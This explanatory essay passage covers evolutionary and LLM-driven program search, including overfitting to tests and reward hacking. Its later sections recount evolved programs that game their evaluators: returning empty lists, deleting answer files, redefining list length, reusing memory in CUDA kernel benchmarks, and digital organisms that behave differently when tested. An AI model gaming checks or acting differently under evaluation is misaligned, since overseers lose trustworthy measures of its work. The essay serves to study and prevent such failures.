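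AlphaEvolve can also take clarity into account directly. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used it to evolve small programs that predict how a player will behave in rock-paper-scissors. They had records of 411 people playing 300-round games against simple bots, and had four LLMs play against the same bots. The search had two objectives. One was how well a program predicted the player's moves, and the other was Halstead effort, an old software measure of how hard a program is to understand:

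effort = (distinct operators ÷ 2) × (operands ÷ distinct operands) × total symbols × log₂(distinct symbols)

Operands are the variables and constants. Halstead effort is 15 for n × (n − 1), about 208 for the 21-node league formula, and less than 5 for sin(cos(n)). So sin(cos(n)) is by far the easiest of the three by Halstead effort, but the hardest by the survey equation. Designers who choose different measures of clarity could end up with quite different programs.

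Wang and colleagues took the simplest program whose predictions were almost as good as the best, choosing only from programs that no other program beat on both objectives. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash count how often each move follows each other move. The difference matters a lot against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The bot plays all three equally often, so counting each move doesn't help predict the next one, but counting which move follows which makes the bot fully predictable. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why the Gemini models won more often than people did.

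The best-fitting evolved programs predicted people's moves about as well as a neural network did, and they predicted the moves of three of the four LLMs better than the network did. Wang and colleagues think the network was more prone to overfitting. But a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does, and the researchers treat the programs as hypotheses about the players' strategies.

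### What clarity costs

Several of these studies produced clearer programs with little loss in performance, but they mostly compared one kind of program with another. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, November 2026) measured what is lost by asking for a program instead of a direct answer. It used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. An LLM can either draw the answer directly or write a program that turns each example input into its output, which anyone can check by running the program.

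The same LLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 93 of 120 puzzles when it answered directly, while the best method that required a program solved 68. The comparison slightly favours direct answers, which used 16.7 LLM calls per puzzle, because the program methods were allowed at most 16. The gap grew to more than 30 puzzles in a repeat of the experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so better models may not close it.

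Evolved programs also took more computation than direct answers, needing 5.2 LLM calls per puzzle rather than 1.4 to reach a score of about 64. The evolutionary search can offset some of this by stopping once it has programs that reproduce all the examples, a signal that direct answering lacks. With a limit of 16 calls, the search left 49% of them unused on average.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call a program an explanation if it reproduces every example, so an explanation can be checked but isn't necessarily clear. To make the programs clearer, they had the LLM write them with a vocabulary of 91 functions designed for these puzzles, which gave readers a limited number of parts to learn. With two LLM calls per puzzle, these programs scored 49.2 on average, compared with 54.2 for ordinary Python. Evolution then narrowed the gap, raising the scores to 58.4 and 60.3 without any more LLM calls.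 Random edits seem to work better on programs with a small, regular vocabulary, which partly makes up for the LLM being less fluent in it.

Restricting the vocabulary reduced accuracy more in the other experiment, where AlphaEvolve wrote programs to correct errors in a quantum computer. Its best program in a vocabulary of 38 operations failed 4.26% of the time and took 53 milliseconds per attempt. With unrestricted Python, it produced one that failed only 1.95% of the time but took 168 milliseconds. The restricted program might still be the better choice where speed matters, as it often does in quantum computing.

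The most informative part of the study is the 28 puzzles that the LLM could solve only by answering directly. For 27 of them, the researchers had found a program that reproduced every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

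## Why can an evolved program pass every test and still be wrong?

Tests check a program in some cases and usually leave many others unchecked. In a small enough example, we can count how many wrong programs pass.

Suppose four judges each vote yes or no on a contestant, and someone wants a program that accepts the contestant if at least three judges vote yes. The votes can fall in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A program gives one of two answers in each case, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions it could compute. If the tests cover 12 of the cases, they leave the answers in the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 functions pass every test, and only one of them is the function the person wanted.

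Testing one of the missing cases would halve the number of functions that pass. But most real programs have too many cases to test them all. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, so even a million tests would leave nearly all of them unchecked.

### Which passing program the search finds

The search doesn't choose among the 16 functions at random. Suppose the four untested cases are the ones in which judges A and B both vote yes, and programs can contain only AND and OR. This program passes all 12 tests:

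C and D and (A or B)

It is wrong because it always requires a yes from both C and D, so it rejects a contestant who has the votes of A, B and C. The intended program is longer:

(A and B and (C or D)) or (C and D and (A or B))

The wrong program is shorter than the right one, with seven nodes rather than 15. A search that starts from small programs or penalizes length will probably find the wrong one first, and most runs stop once a program passes every test.

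The designer's choice of operations matters a lot here. With only AND and OR, an extra yes vote can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, so programs can express just five of the 16 functions. If the designer also supplied the number of yes votes as an input and a way to compare numbers, the right program would be "votes ≥ 3", which has only three nodes, so the search would probably find it early.

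The result also depends on which programs crossover and mutation can reach. They could turn the seven-node program into the right one by adding the missing branch, all at once or in pieces. But every version along the way passes all 12 tests, so selection doesn't favour these changes over any others that leave the score unchanged.

Many random changes to ordinary software don't affect its test score either. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random changes to 22 working programs, including the file compressor bzip2 and the search tool grep. Each change copied, deleted or swapped pieces of the source code or compiled code. The researchers changed only code that the tests ran, yet 36.8% of the changed versions passed every test, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2%.

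Weak tests partly explain why changed programs still pass. The average share that passed was 43.7% for programs from ordinary software projects, whose tests often missed much of the code, and 26.7% for four sorting programs whose tests ran every line. But many of the changes were harmless. Schulte and colleagues inspected 35 changed versions of one sorting program that had passed the tests, and all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, which the researchers' specification allowed. If another program had to read that output and required exactly one space, all 12 might have been faulty.

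In another experiment, Schulte and colleagues put a bug into each of 11 programs and held back the test that would reveal it. They then generated 5,000 changed versions of each program, all of which passed the remaining tests. For eight of the 11 programs, a random change happened to fix the bug in at least one version, but that version scored the same on the remaining tests as those that still had the bug. Random changes can also break untested behaviour without being detected, and there are usually many more ways to break a program than to fix it.

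### Repairs that passed the tests

The clearest evidence that this happens in practice comes from GenProg, a system that uses genetic programming to repair bugs in existing programs. It starts from a program that fails at least one test, deletes code or inserts code copied from elsewhere in the same program, and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

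Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the repairs, or patches, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave the right outputs even on the original tests, because some of the scripts that ran those tests didn't check the output. The other 18 bugs had patches that passed every test, but GenProg had correctly fixed only two of those bugs.

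For 36 of the 105 supposed bugs, GenProg had to reproduce a deliberate change the developers had made to what the program did, rather than fix a bug. This is hard for a system that can only delete and copy existing code.

Most of the GenProg patches that passed the tests removed the faulty feature instead of fixing it. Of these 110 patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. If a feature fails one test and no other test uses it, deleting it can raise the score to the maximum. A human programmer knows to keep the feature, so tests that are good enough for people can be too weak for an automatic search.

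Qi and colleagues then built a system called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found test-passing patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, slightly more than GenProg in both cases. This suggests that GenProg's evolutionary search added nothing on these bugs. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair*, a 2020 paper on a related repair method, cites a manual check of GenProg's patches for Java programs, which also found that a large majority were incorrect.

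This is a form of overfitting, which means doing well on the cases used for selection and worse on new ones. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured it on 998 buggy versions of six small homework programs. Each program had two independent test sets. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and a tool generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a correct solution. GenProg evolved patches using only the instructor's tests, and the median patch that passed all of them passed 75.0% of the other set.

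Smith and colleagues got the same median from TrpAutoRepair, which tries random single edits instead of evolving patches. When the students fixed their own programs, they overfitted about as much as the tools did. Any process that keeps changing a program until it passes a fixed set of tests therefore runs this risk, whether or not it uses evolution.

The risk was greatest for programs that already passed most of their tests before the repair. The researchers concluded that, on these programs, both tools were more likely to break working behaviour than to fix what was broken.

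### How much better tests help

Writing more tests helps. When Smith and colleagues gave the tools a larger share of the instructor's tests, the resulting patches did better on the generated tests. The source of the tests also mattered. When the researchers instead used the generated tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to check it, the patches overfitted much more. The instructor had divided the possible inputs into kinds and picked one of each, which may have covered the requirements better than generated tests based on the structure of one solution.

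However, better tests can only reject wrong programs, and the search still has to find a correct one. Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed GenProg's incorrect patches and corrected the faulty scripts. When they repeated every run that had produced an incorrect patch, GenProg produced no patches.

They suggest two explanations. The first is that GenProg may have been unable to express the patches it needed. Another repair system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could do so for only three of those 20. The second is that the score gave the search little guidance. Most of the original programs failed just one test, so a candidate could improve on the original by only one test, and there were no intermediate scores to show progress towards a fix.

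Getting no patch is still much better than getting a wrong one that looks right. Stronger tests are therefore good protection against false confidence, even when they don't lead to a working program.

Generating the extra tests automatically is hard because somebody has to know the correct output for each new input. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried two ways of adding generated tests to a repair system on 224 bugs in Java programs. The new tests could change which patch the system produced, but they weren't effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones.

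### Programs evolved from examples

Evolution does much better at this when it builds small programs from many examples. Researchers often measure this with two sets of programming exercises, the Program Synthesis Benchmark suites PSB1 and PSB2. PSB1 has 29 problems from introductory courses, and PSB2 has 25 somewhat harder ones.

Helmuth and Kelly (2021), in *PSB2*, ran PushGP, a system that evolves programs in the Push language, 100 times on each of the 25 problems. Each run used 200 training cases, which included hand-picked unusual inputs. If a program passed all 200, the researchers simplified it automatically and tried it on 2,000 unseen cases. They report how many programs passed everything and what proportion of the training successes this was, which together give these counts:

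| Problem | Passed all training cases | Also passed all unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Character | 66 | 57 |
| Substitution Cipher | 61 | 60 |
| Fuel Cost | 50 | 50 |
| Twitter | 42 | 31 |
| Fizz Buzz | 26 | 25 |
| GCD | 12 | 8 |
| Bouncing Balls | 2 | 0 |
| Seven other problems | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 284 | 256 |

On the remaining 11 problems, no program passed even the training cases. When the search failed, it was usually because it found no program that passed the training cases. About 90% of the programs that did pass them also passed the unseen cases.

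That is much better than the number of possible functions would suggest. Memorising 200 varied answers would take a very long program, so a program that passes all 200 tests usually has to compute something close to the general rule. This reasoning applies less to GenProg, which started with a mostly working program and often had to change the result of only one test.

An evolved program may be wrong only in rare cases. In the Twitter problem, the program must print the length of a tweet, or print that the tweet has too many characters if it has more than 140. A program that set the limit at 141 would be wrong only for tweets of exactly 141 characters, which a set of tests could easily miss.

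Unseen cases can also miss such errors. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has an 82% chance of passing 2,000 random cases. Helmuth and Kelly also put all the hand-picked inputs into the training set, so the unseen set contains only randomly generated ones. A program that passes all unseen cases is therefore probably right on nearly all inputs like those, but it may still fail on some inputs.

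Overfitting is also the normal result on some problems. On Super Anagrams, a PSB1 problem, 14 evolved programs passed every training case, but none passed the unseen ones.

An LLM can use a description of the task as well as examples. In the judges problem, the words "at least three votes" settle all four untested cases. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) compared genetic programming with LLMs on PSB2, using 200 and 50 training examples, and its subtitle is "No Clear Winners". LLMs have become much better at programming since then, so this verdict may be out of date.

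### Simplifying the winner

The 14 failures on Super Anagrams come from *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017), which shows how to reduce overfitting with little computation. The method removes random pieces of a finished program and keeps the shorter version only if its error on every training case stays the same. It repeats this 10,000 times, which takes as many program evaluations as ten generations with a population of 1,000.

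The researchers tried five versions of the method on programs for 24 PSB1 problems. Most programs shrank to half their size or less. On all but one problem, the share of programs that passed the unseen cases rose or stayed the same. It rose by up to 25% on a problem called Median.

Unlike algebraic rewriting, this method preserves only the training results. It can therefore make a program more accurate by deleting code that has no effect on the training cases but causes errors on other inputs, like the extra product in the long league formula.

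Simplification can also make a correct program wrong. Deleting "A and B and (C or D)" from the 15-node program for the judges changes none of the 12 test results but leaves the wrong seven-node program. The results of Helmuth and colleagues suggest that simplification improves programs more often than it makes them worse, at least for programs evolved by PushGP.

Smith and colleagues found no such benefit when they minimised GenProg's patches. This makes sense if the one edit a patch needs to pass the tests is itself harmful, because removing the other edits leaves it in place. Simplification works moderately well when the fault lies in spare code, but it doesn't help when the faulty code is what produces the high score. It still takes little enough effort to be worth trying, provided someone then checks the shorter program on new cases.

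### Comparing programs case by case

Lexicase selection, another popular technique, picks parents by comparing programs on one test case at a time, rather than by adding up each program's errors.

To pick each parent, the computer puts the cases in a new random order. It keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then only the best of those on the second, and continues until one program is left or the cases run out. If several remain, it picks one at random.

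Take the starting population from the football league example:

| Program | Error for 1 team | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams | Total error | Orders in which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n × n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 of 24 |
| n − 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 5 of 24 |

If the one-team league comes first, n − 1 wins immediately because it is the only program that gets this case exactly right. If the four-team league comes first, n × n wins. In a tournament between two different programs, n × n would win whenever the computer drew it, and the constant 3 would never win.

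Lexicase selection therefore keeps programs that do unusually well on some tests, even if their total error is high. This is useful because crossover can combine their strengths, as it did when it produced the correct formula from n × n and n − 1.

Lexicase selection works well as a search method. Helmuth and colleagues report that it had the highest success rates of the selection methods tried on PSB1 and solved the most problems. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) calls it a state-of-the-art approach both for evolving programs and for fitting formulas to data. Helmuth and Kelly used it for their PSB2 runs and note that a later variant, which compares programs on a random sample of the cases, found a few solutions to four problems that their runs had not solved.

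But lexicase selection does little to prevent overfitting. It can't distinguish between two programs that both pass every test, so it would treat the right and wrong programs for the judges equally. All 14 faulty Super Anagrams programs came from runs that used it.

### Why the best score is usually too high

The wrong programs described so far had perfect scores, but many searches try to improve a score with no obvious maximum, such as prediction accuracy. These scores usually contain some error, perhaps because the evaluator uses random numbers or because the test cases happen to suit some programs better than others. Picking the program with the highest score therefore tends to favour programs whose scores were raised by error.

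A simple model shows how large this effect can be:

score = true quality + error

Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and error, which are independent and each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve is 3.24 on average, so the highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average only half of the winning score, about 2.3, is true quality. A second evaluation of the winner, with an independent error, would give a score of about 2.3 on average.

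| Candidates | Average winning score | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

In this model, a longer search still finds better programs, but the gap between the winning score and the program's true quality also grows. In a real run, selection repeats every generation. If the error comes from a fixed set of test cases, children can inherit it along with the code, and the search can build on it.

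A small experiment in *Beyond the Hype*, which tested evolved bin-packing rules on many kinds of list, probably shows this effect. The researchers tried to improve the numbers in c12, the FunSearch rule made of simple conditions, with a standard tuning program that ran 5,000 evaluations on five lists. The tuned rule did worse than the original on other lists with the same spread of item sizes. For lists of 1,000 items, its excess over the theoretical minimum number of bins rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than BestFit. The researchers don't explain the decline, but five lists are very few, and numbers that suit them may not suit others.

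Kramár and colleagues ran into the same problem on a larger scale when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search scored each design on validation data, and the researchers kept separate test data for the final comparison. The evolved designs beat the starting design by less on the test data than on the validation data. The researchers blame this partly on lucky training runs. The gain was still useful, with weighted test error falling from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the best evolved one.

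Luck may not be the only cause, because the test data also differed from the validation data on purpose. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts were all about coding in the test data, but none were in the validation data. The study doesn't separate the two effects.

The test results also show a problem that isn't visible in the overall error. The search's score included attacks hidden in very long prompts but not jailbreaks, which here are attack requests altered with known tricks for getting past an LLM's safeguards.

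| Share of attacks missed | Starting design | Early evolved design | Final evolved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long prompts (in the score) | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Known jailbreaks (not in the score) | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |

The evolved probes became far better at what the score measured but worse at something it left out. Some of the change could come from the cut-off each probe uses to decide what counts as an attack, because the researchers set it separately for each design. But a user who saw only the overall error would not know that the early design missed 42% of known jailbreaks.

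Evaluating each candidate several times, as Kramár and colleagues did, is a good way to reduce the effect of luck. In the simple model, averaging four independent evaluations of each of the 1,000 candidates raises the winner's true quality from 2.3 to about 2.9. Using the same number of evaluations to test 4,000 candidates once each raises it only to about 2.6.

Repetition doesn't help with errors that stay the same each time, such as a missing kind of prompt. For these, Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run, checking measurements the search doesn't optimize, and fixing the evaluator before a larger run. This is sensible, but someone who keeps revising the evaluator until the held-out results look good is selecting on those results too, and needs fresh data for the final check.

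### When the cases themselves change

An evolved program can also do well on new cases of the kind it evolved on but fail badly on other kinds. *Beyond the Hype* compared five rules produced by LLM-driven evolution with five standard ones, using 6,064 lists from 12 collections. Bin capacity ranged from 50 to 1.5 million units.

BestFit came first overall. c12 was second, although it was never the sole winner on any collection. c14, the rule that Herrmann and Pallez needed experiments to explain, was the worst of the ten on every collection:

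| Lists | Extra bins used by c14 | Extra bins used by BestFit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 items, with sizes like those c14 evolved on | 0.69% | 4.14% |
| All 12 collections | 113.21% | 5.85% |

c14 is excellent on new lists of the kind it evolved on, but on other lists it uses more than twice the theoretical minimum number of bins. One of the 12 collections had item sizes from another Weibull distribution, with the same general shape as the sizes c14 evolved on, and c14 was still the worst.

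Performance on familiar lists also did not predict which evolved rule would do better elsewhere. Liu and colleagues produced one packing rule with EoH, which evolves descriptions together with code, and another by evolving code alone. In their own tests on Weibull lists, the EoH rule always did better. In the wider comparison, the code-only rule worked in more places. It came fourth, ahead of the EoH rule, and was the best of all ten on the new Weibull collection.

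Adjusting the numbers in the evolved rules barely changed the overall results. The researchers suggest that the rules are too specialised for tuning to help.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved c14 for only one kind of list, so it would be unfair to call it simply wrong. It becomes wrong when someone wants a general rule for bins and takes c14's original score as evidence that it is one. The most direct remedy is to include several kinds of list in the evaluator, although a rule that handles them all would probably lose some of c14's advantage on the kind it was evolved for.

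## How do evolved programs earn high scores without doing the task?

c14 packs items very well on the kind of list it evolved for. Other evolved programs have earned excellent scores without doing their task on any input. One sorting program returned an empty list every time, and a program that should have discarded most of an LLM's stored data kept all of it. These are cases of reward hacking. People often call a gap in the specification a loophole, and a way of using it an exploit.

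Some programs score well because the evaluator doesn't check a property that everyone took for granted, or because it calculates the right property wrongly. Others interfere with their own scoring or behave differently during tests.

### A requirement that nobody checked

MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a program-repair system, on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*).

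A simple check for order compares each number with the next and counts the pairs that are the wrong way round. Here are some possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 2:

| Output | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Empty list | 0 |

An empty list has no pairs, so none can be out of order. Sorting also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, which these tests did not check.

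In another project, the fitness function limited each program's processor time to stop programs from running forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time. Lehman and colleagues say that in each GenProg case they describe, researchers eventually got proper repairs by changing the fitness function or banning the behaviour.

A missing check also let programs earn high scores in CacheCraft, which evolves programs that decide which tokens' data an LLM should discard. CacheCraft scored each program by how well the LLM then performed on a benchmark, without checking that the program had discarded the required amount of data. Two runs produced programs that scored 95.6, almost matching the LLM's score of 95.7 with nothing discarded. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious because the programs were supposed to discard 88% of the data. They inspected the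 tokens and found that both programs had kept all of them.

The cause was that the LLM had deleted a few characters of code. The original code moved the best tokens to the end of the list, then returned only that last part. The deleted characters were the instruction that selected it. With 100 tokens and room for 12, the original would return 12 tokens, and the edited version would return all 100 in a different order. The evaluator didn't count the returned tokens. With the instruction restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

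The same thing happened in a longer run of 1,500 rounds. At round 1,073 the best program did the task, discarding 83% of the data and scoring 90.7. By round 1,264 a program that kept all the data had replaced it, scoring 95.6. This time the LLM had changed code that comments marked as off limits, but the prompt didn't mention the markers and the software didn't enforce them. Poudel and colleagues now count the tokens each program returns, and reject any program that breaks the rule instead of giving it a low score.

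In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) audited 600 runs of three LLM-driven systems and found a similar problem. One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The top program scored 21,277 but scheduled only three transactions, which presumably finish almost immediately. The best program that scheduled all 300 scored about 4,400.

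This exploit made the system that produced it seem to do 5.06 times as well as asking the same LLM for many independent programs. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled everything, the ratio fell to 1.02.

### An evaluator that miscalculated

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

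Computers often store a number in a fixed amount of space. A 16-bit counter, for example, can go up to 65,535, and adding one more takes it back to 0. Feldt's simulator could overflow in the same way when it calculated the force on the aircraft's hook. If a controller applied an enormous force, the result could exceed the limit, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so the controller earned a perfect score.

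Feldt had specified the right goal, so only the simulator needed correcting. The experience also led him to suggest deliberately using evolution to find software bugs.

Some AlphaEvolve programs have exploited a different kind of miscalculation. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical experiments, and one cause was that the evaluator checked conditions only at sample points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This function passes:

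0.1 − sin²(10πx)

The function equals 0.1 at all 11 checked points but falls to −0.9 halfway between them. If dipping below zero improves the score, selection will favour functions that dip between the points. Checking at intervals of 0.05 would catch this function, but 0.1 − sin²(20πx) would pass the finer check too.

Georgiev and colleagues also mention evaluators that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable LLMs. They conclude that such experiments need carefully designed evaluators.

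Correcting one error in the scoring model doesn't always solve the problem. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, which they scored with a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which is physically impossible. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search produced an arrangement that violated a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

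### A program that affects its own score

Another GenProg experiment compared each program's output with text files that held the correct answers. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers read the programs and found that they were still clearly broken. One had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with the files missing, the test gave every program a perfect score.

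AlphaEvolve programs cannot edit the evaluator, but they can affect how it behaves. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. One mathematician described an exploit in which the program defined its own list type and redefined the list's length.

An evolved program can inflate its score by exploiting the fact that Python lets programmers define new kinds of list, including the code that calculates a list's length. Suppose an evaluator scores a set of points by checking the length of the list that contains them. A program could return a list of five points whose length is calculated as a million. The evaluator would run exactly as its designer wrote it and still produce a meaningless score. It could prevent this particular trick by copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them.

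Participants often judged a run by looking at the mathematical objects and pictures it produced, because the programs could be over 1,000 lines long. When they found an exploit, they typically changed the experiment and restarted it. One participant said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort.

In their audit, Oved and colleagues found a similar weakness in Cloudcast, a task in which programs had to plan a cheap way to send data across a network. The simulator calculated the cost from network data included in the submitted plan. Some plans contained false data, which made the calculated cost a fraction of the true cost. Running these programs again gave the same low cost. The researchers found the problem only by comparing the network in each plan with the real one.

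The best-known recent case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in February 2025. It uses LLMs and evolution to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The kernels were meant to run standard operations faster while still producing the right output. Sakana AI reported that the system had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, by a median factor of 1.52, and some operations by a factor of 50 or more.

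Outsiders then tried to reproduce the results. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the evaluation was at fault. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company acknowledged that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

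Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit that relies on reused memory. The evaluator first runs a standard version of the operation to get the correct answer, then runs the new kernel. If the kernel's output goes in the same block of memory, the correct answer may still be there, so a kernel that does nothing can appear correct and extremely fast. Other LLM-written solutions on the same benchmark include a real kernel but never call it, and use a ready-made operation instead.

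Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* later presented a stricter benchmark. Existing benchmarks had exploitable loopholes, so the new one tests kernels under more varied conditions. The new system also uses LLMs to look for incorrect kernels.

A program can also raise its score by interfering with its opponents. In a 1997 class competition at the University of Texas at Austin, one entry was a neural network evolved to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. The network won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed.

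A program that can change files or memory outside its own code may also be able to disable or mislead whatever monitors it, which makes an exploit harder to notice.

### A program that behaves differently under test

Charles Ofria, one of the developers of Avida, was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. To study this in isolation, he tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

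Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always gave organisms the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate, but they replicated quickly in the normal environment.

Ofria's filter itself selected for organisms that behaved differently under test. The difference could arise by chance mutation. Suppose 100 mutants replicate faster than their parents, and one of them happens to stop replicating when it receives the test inputs. The test removes the other 99 and leaves that one in the population.

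Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms in Avida can speed themselves up by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors could then replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage during the experiment and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

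A program can also score well by exploiting a pattern in the order of the test items. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were meant to learn which objects were safe to eat. The researchers changed which objects were safe every generation, so the networks couldn't inherit the answers. But food and poison always alternated. The evolved networks ignored the objects and did the opposite of the last correct action.

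The researchers became suspicious when they looked inside these successful networks and found almost no connections and little use of sensory input, a problem the scores had not revealed. Presenting the objects in random order solved it.

### Why selection finds these gaps

The search needs no intention to cheat to produce any of these exploits, because it selects programs only by their scores. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a study that used AlphaEvolve in geometry, says that AlphaEvolve "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness", which is the code that runs and scores the programs.

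Lehman and colleagues point out that exploits are also often easier to reach than real solutions. Repairing a sorting program may require several exact changes, but a single early return can make it produce an empty list. CacheCraft's exploit required deleting only a few characters.

A search is also more likely to find an exploit the more edits it tries. Suppose one edit in 5,000 creates an exploit that scores higher than any real solution. A programmer who writes ten versions has about a 0.2% chance of finding one. A search that tries 5,000 edits has a 63% chance, and one that tries 20,000 has a 98% chance. The programmer is also likely to notice that the program doesn't work and discard it, whereas selection will keep it.

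### How one exploit spreads

Evolutionary search often selects programs with high-scoring exploits as parents, and their children usually inherit the exploit's code. In the worst transaction-scheduling run that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the score that exploit produced.

The settings of Vesper, an LLM-driven system, show how quickly this can happen. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) divided the population into five islands of at most five programs each. Vesper chooses a parent from the top 20% of programs 70% of the time, and from the rest otherwise. On an island of five, the top 20% is one program, so Vesper chooses that program as the parent 70% of the time.

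Suppose an exploit appears on one island and scores higher than any real solution can, and every child of a program with the exploit inherits it and replaces a real solution.

| Exploits on the island | Chance that the next parent is an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 92.5% |

On average, the exploit takes over the whole island after about five more programs.

Islands are meant to stop one idea from taking over the population, but they offer little protection against exploits. After every 50 programs, Vesper copies the top 10% of each island to its neighbours. The islands form a ring, so an exploit can reach all five in two rounds of copying, if each round copies at least one program from each island. FunSearch has the same weakness, because it restarts its worst islands from top programs on the others.

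Vesper normally uses a second LLM agent to review programs and remove exploits before they can become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran it without this review on the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. With the larger of two LLMs, some programs scored more than ten billion. These scores are impossible because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88.

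Yet the exploits don't seem to have ruined these runs. The larger LLM's best valid score was 2.63599 in both sets of runs without the review, and 2.63110 and 2.63599 in the two sets with it. These results don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that the larger LLM did better with the review. The good solutions may have appeared before the exploits took over, or on islands the exploits hadn't reached. Exploits might do more harm on a harder problem that needs a longer search.

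### Random edits and language models

Random mutation can produce only the exploits that its building blocks allow. In the football league example, programs consist of n, constants and arithmetic, so no edit could delete a file or change the length a list returns. GenProg can produce a wider range of exploits because it copies code from the program it is repairing, which may include instructions that affect files. Even so, an exploit usually has to appear within a few edits, because a partial exploit gives a program no advantage in selection.

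An LLM can write almost any code and has learned from many examples of how people write tests, so it can produce exploits that random edits would be very unlikely to find. The list with a false length, for example, needs a new class, a method with exactly the right name, and a return value of the right type. None of these parts raises the score alone, but an LLM can write them all in one edit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes AlphaEvolve's exploits as particularly ingenious because an LLM writes the changes.

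But an LLM can also use the task description. It was trained on many sorting programs, so it is less likely than a random edit to write one that returns nothing. And some LLM-written exploits aren't ingenious. CacheCraft's, for example, looks like an ordinary coding mistake that random mutation could easily have made.

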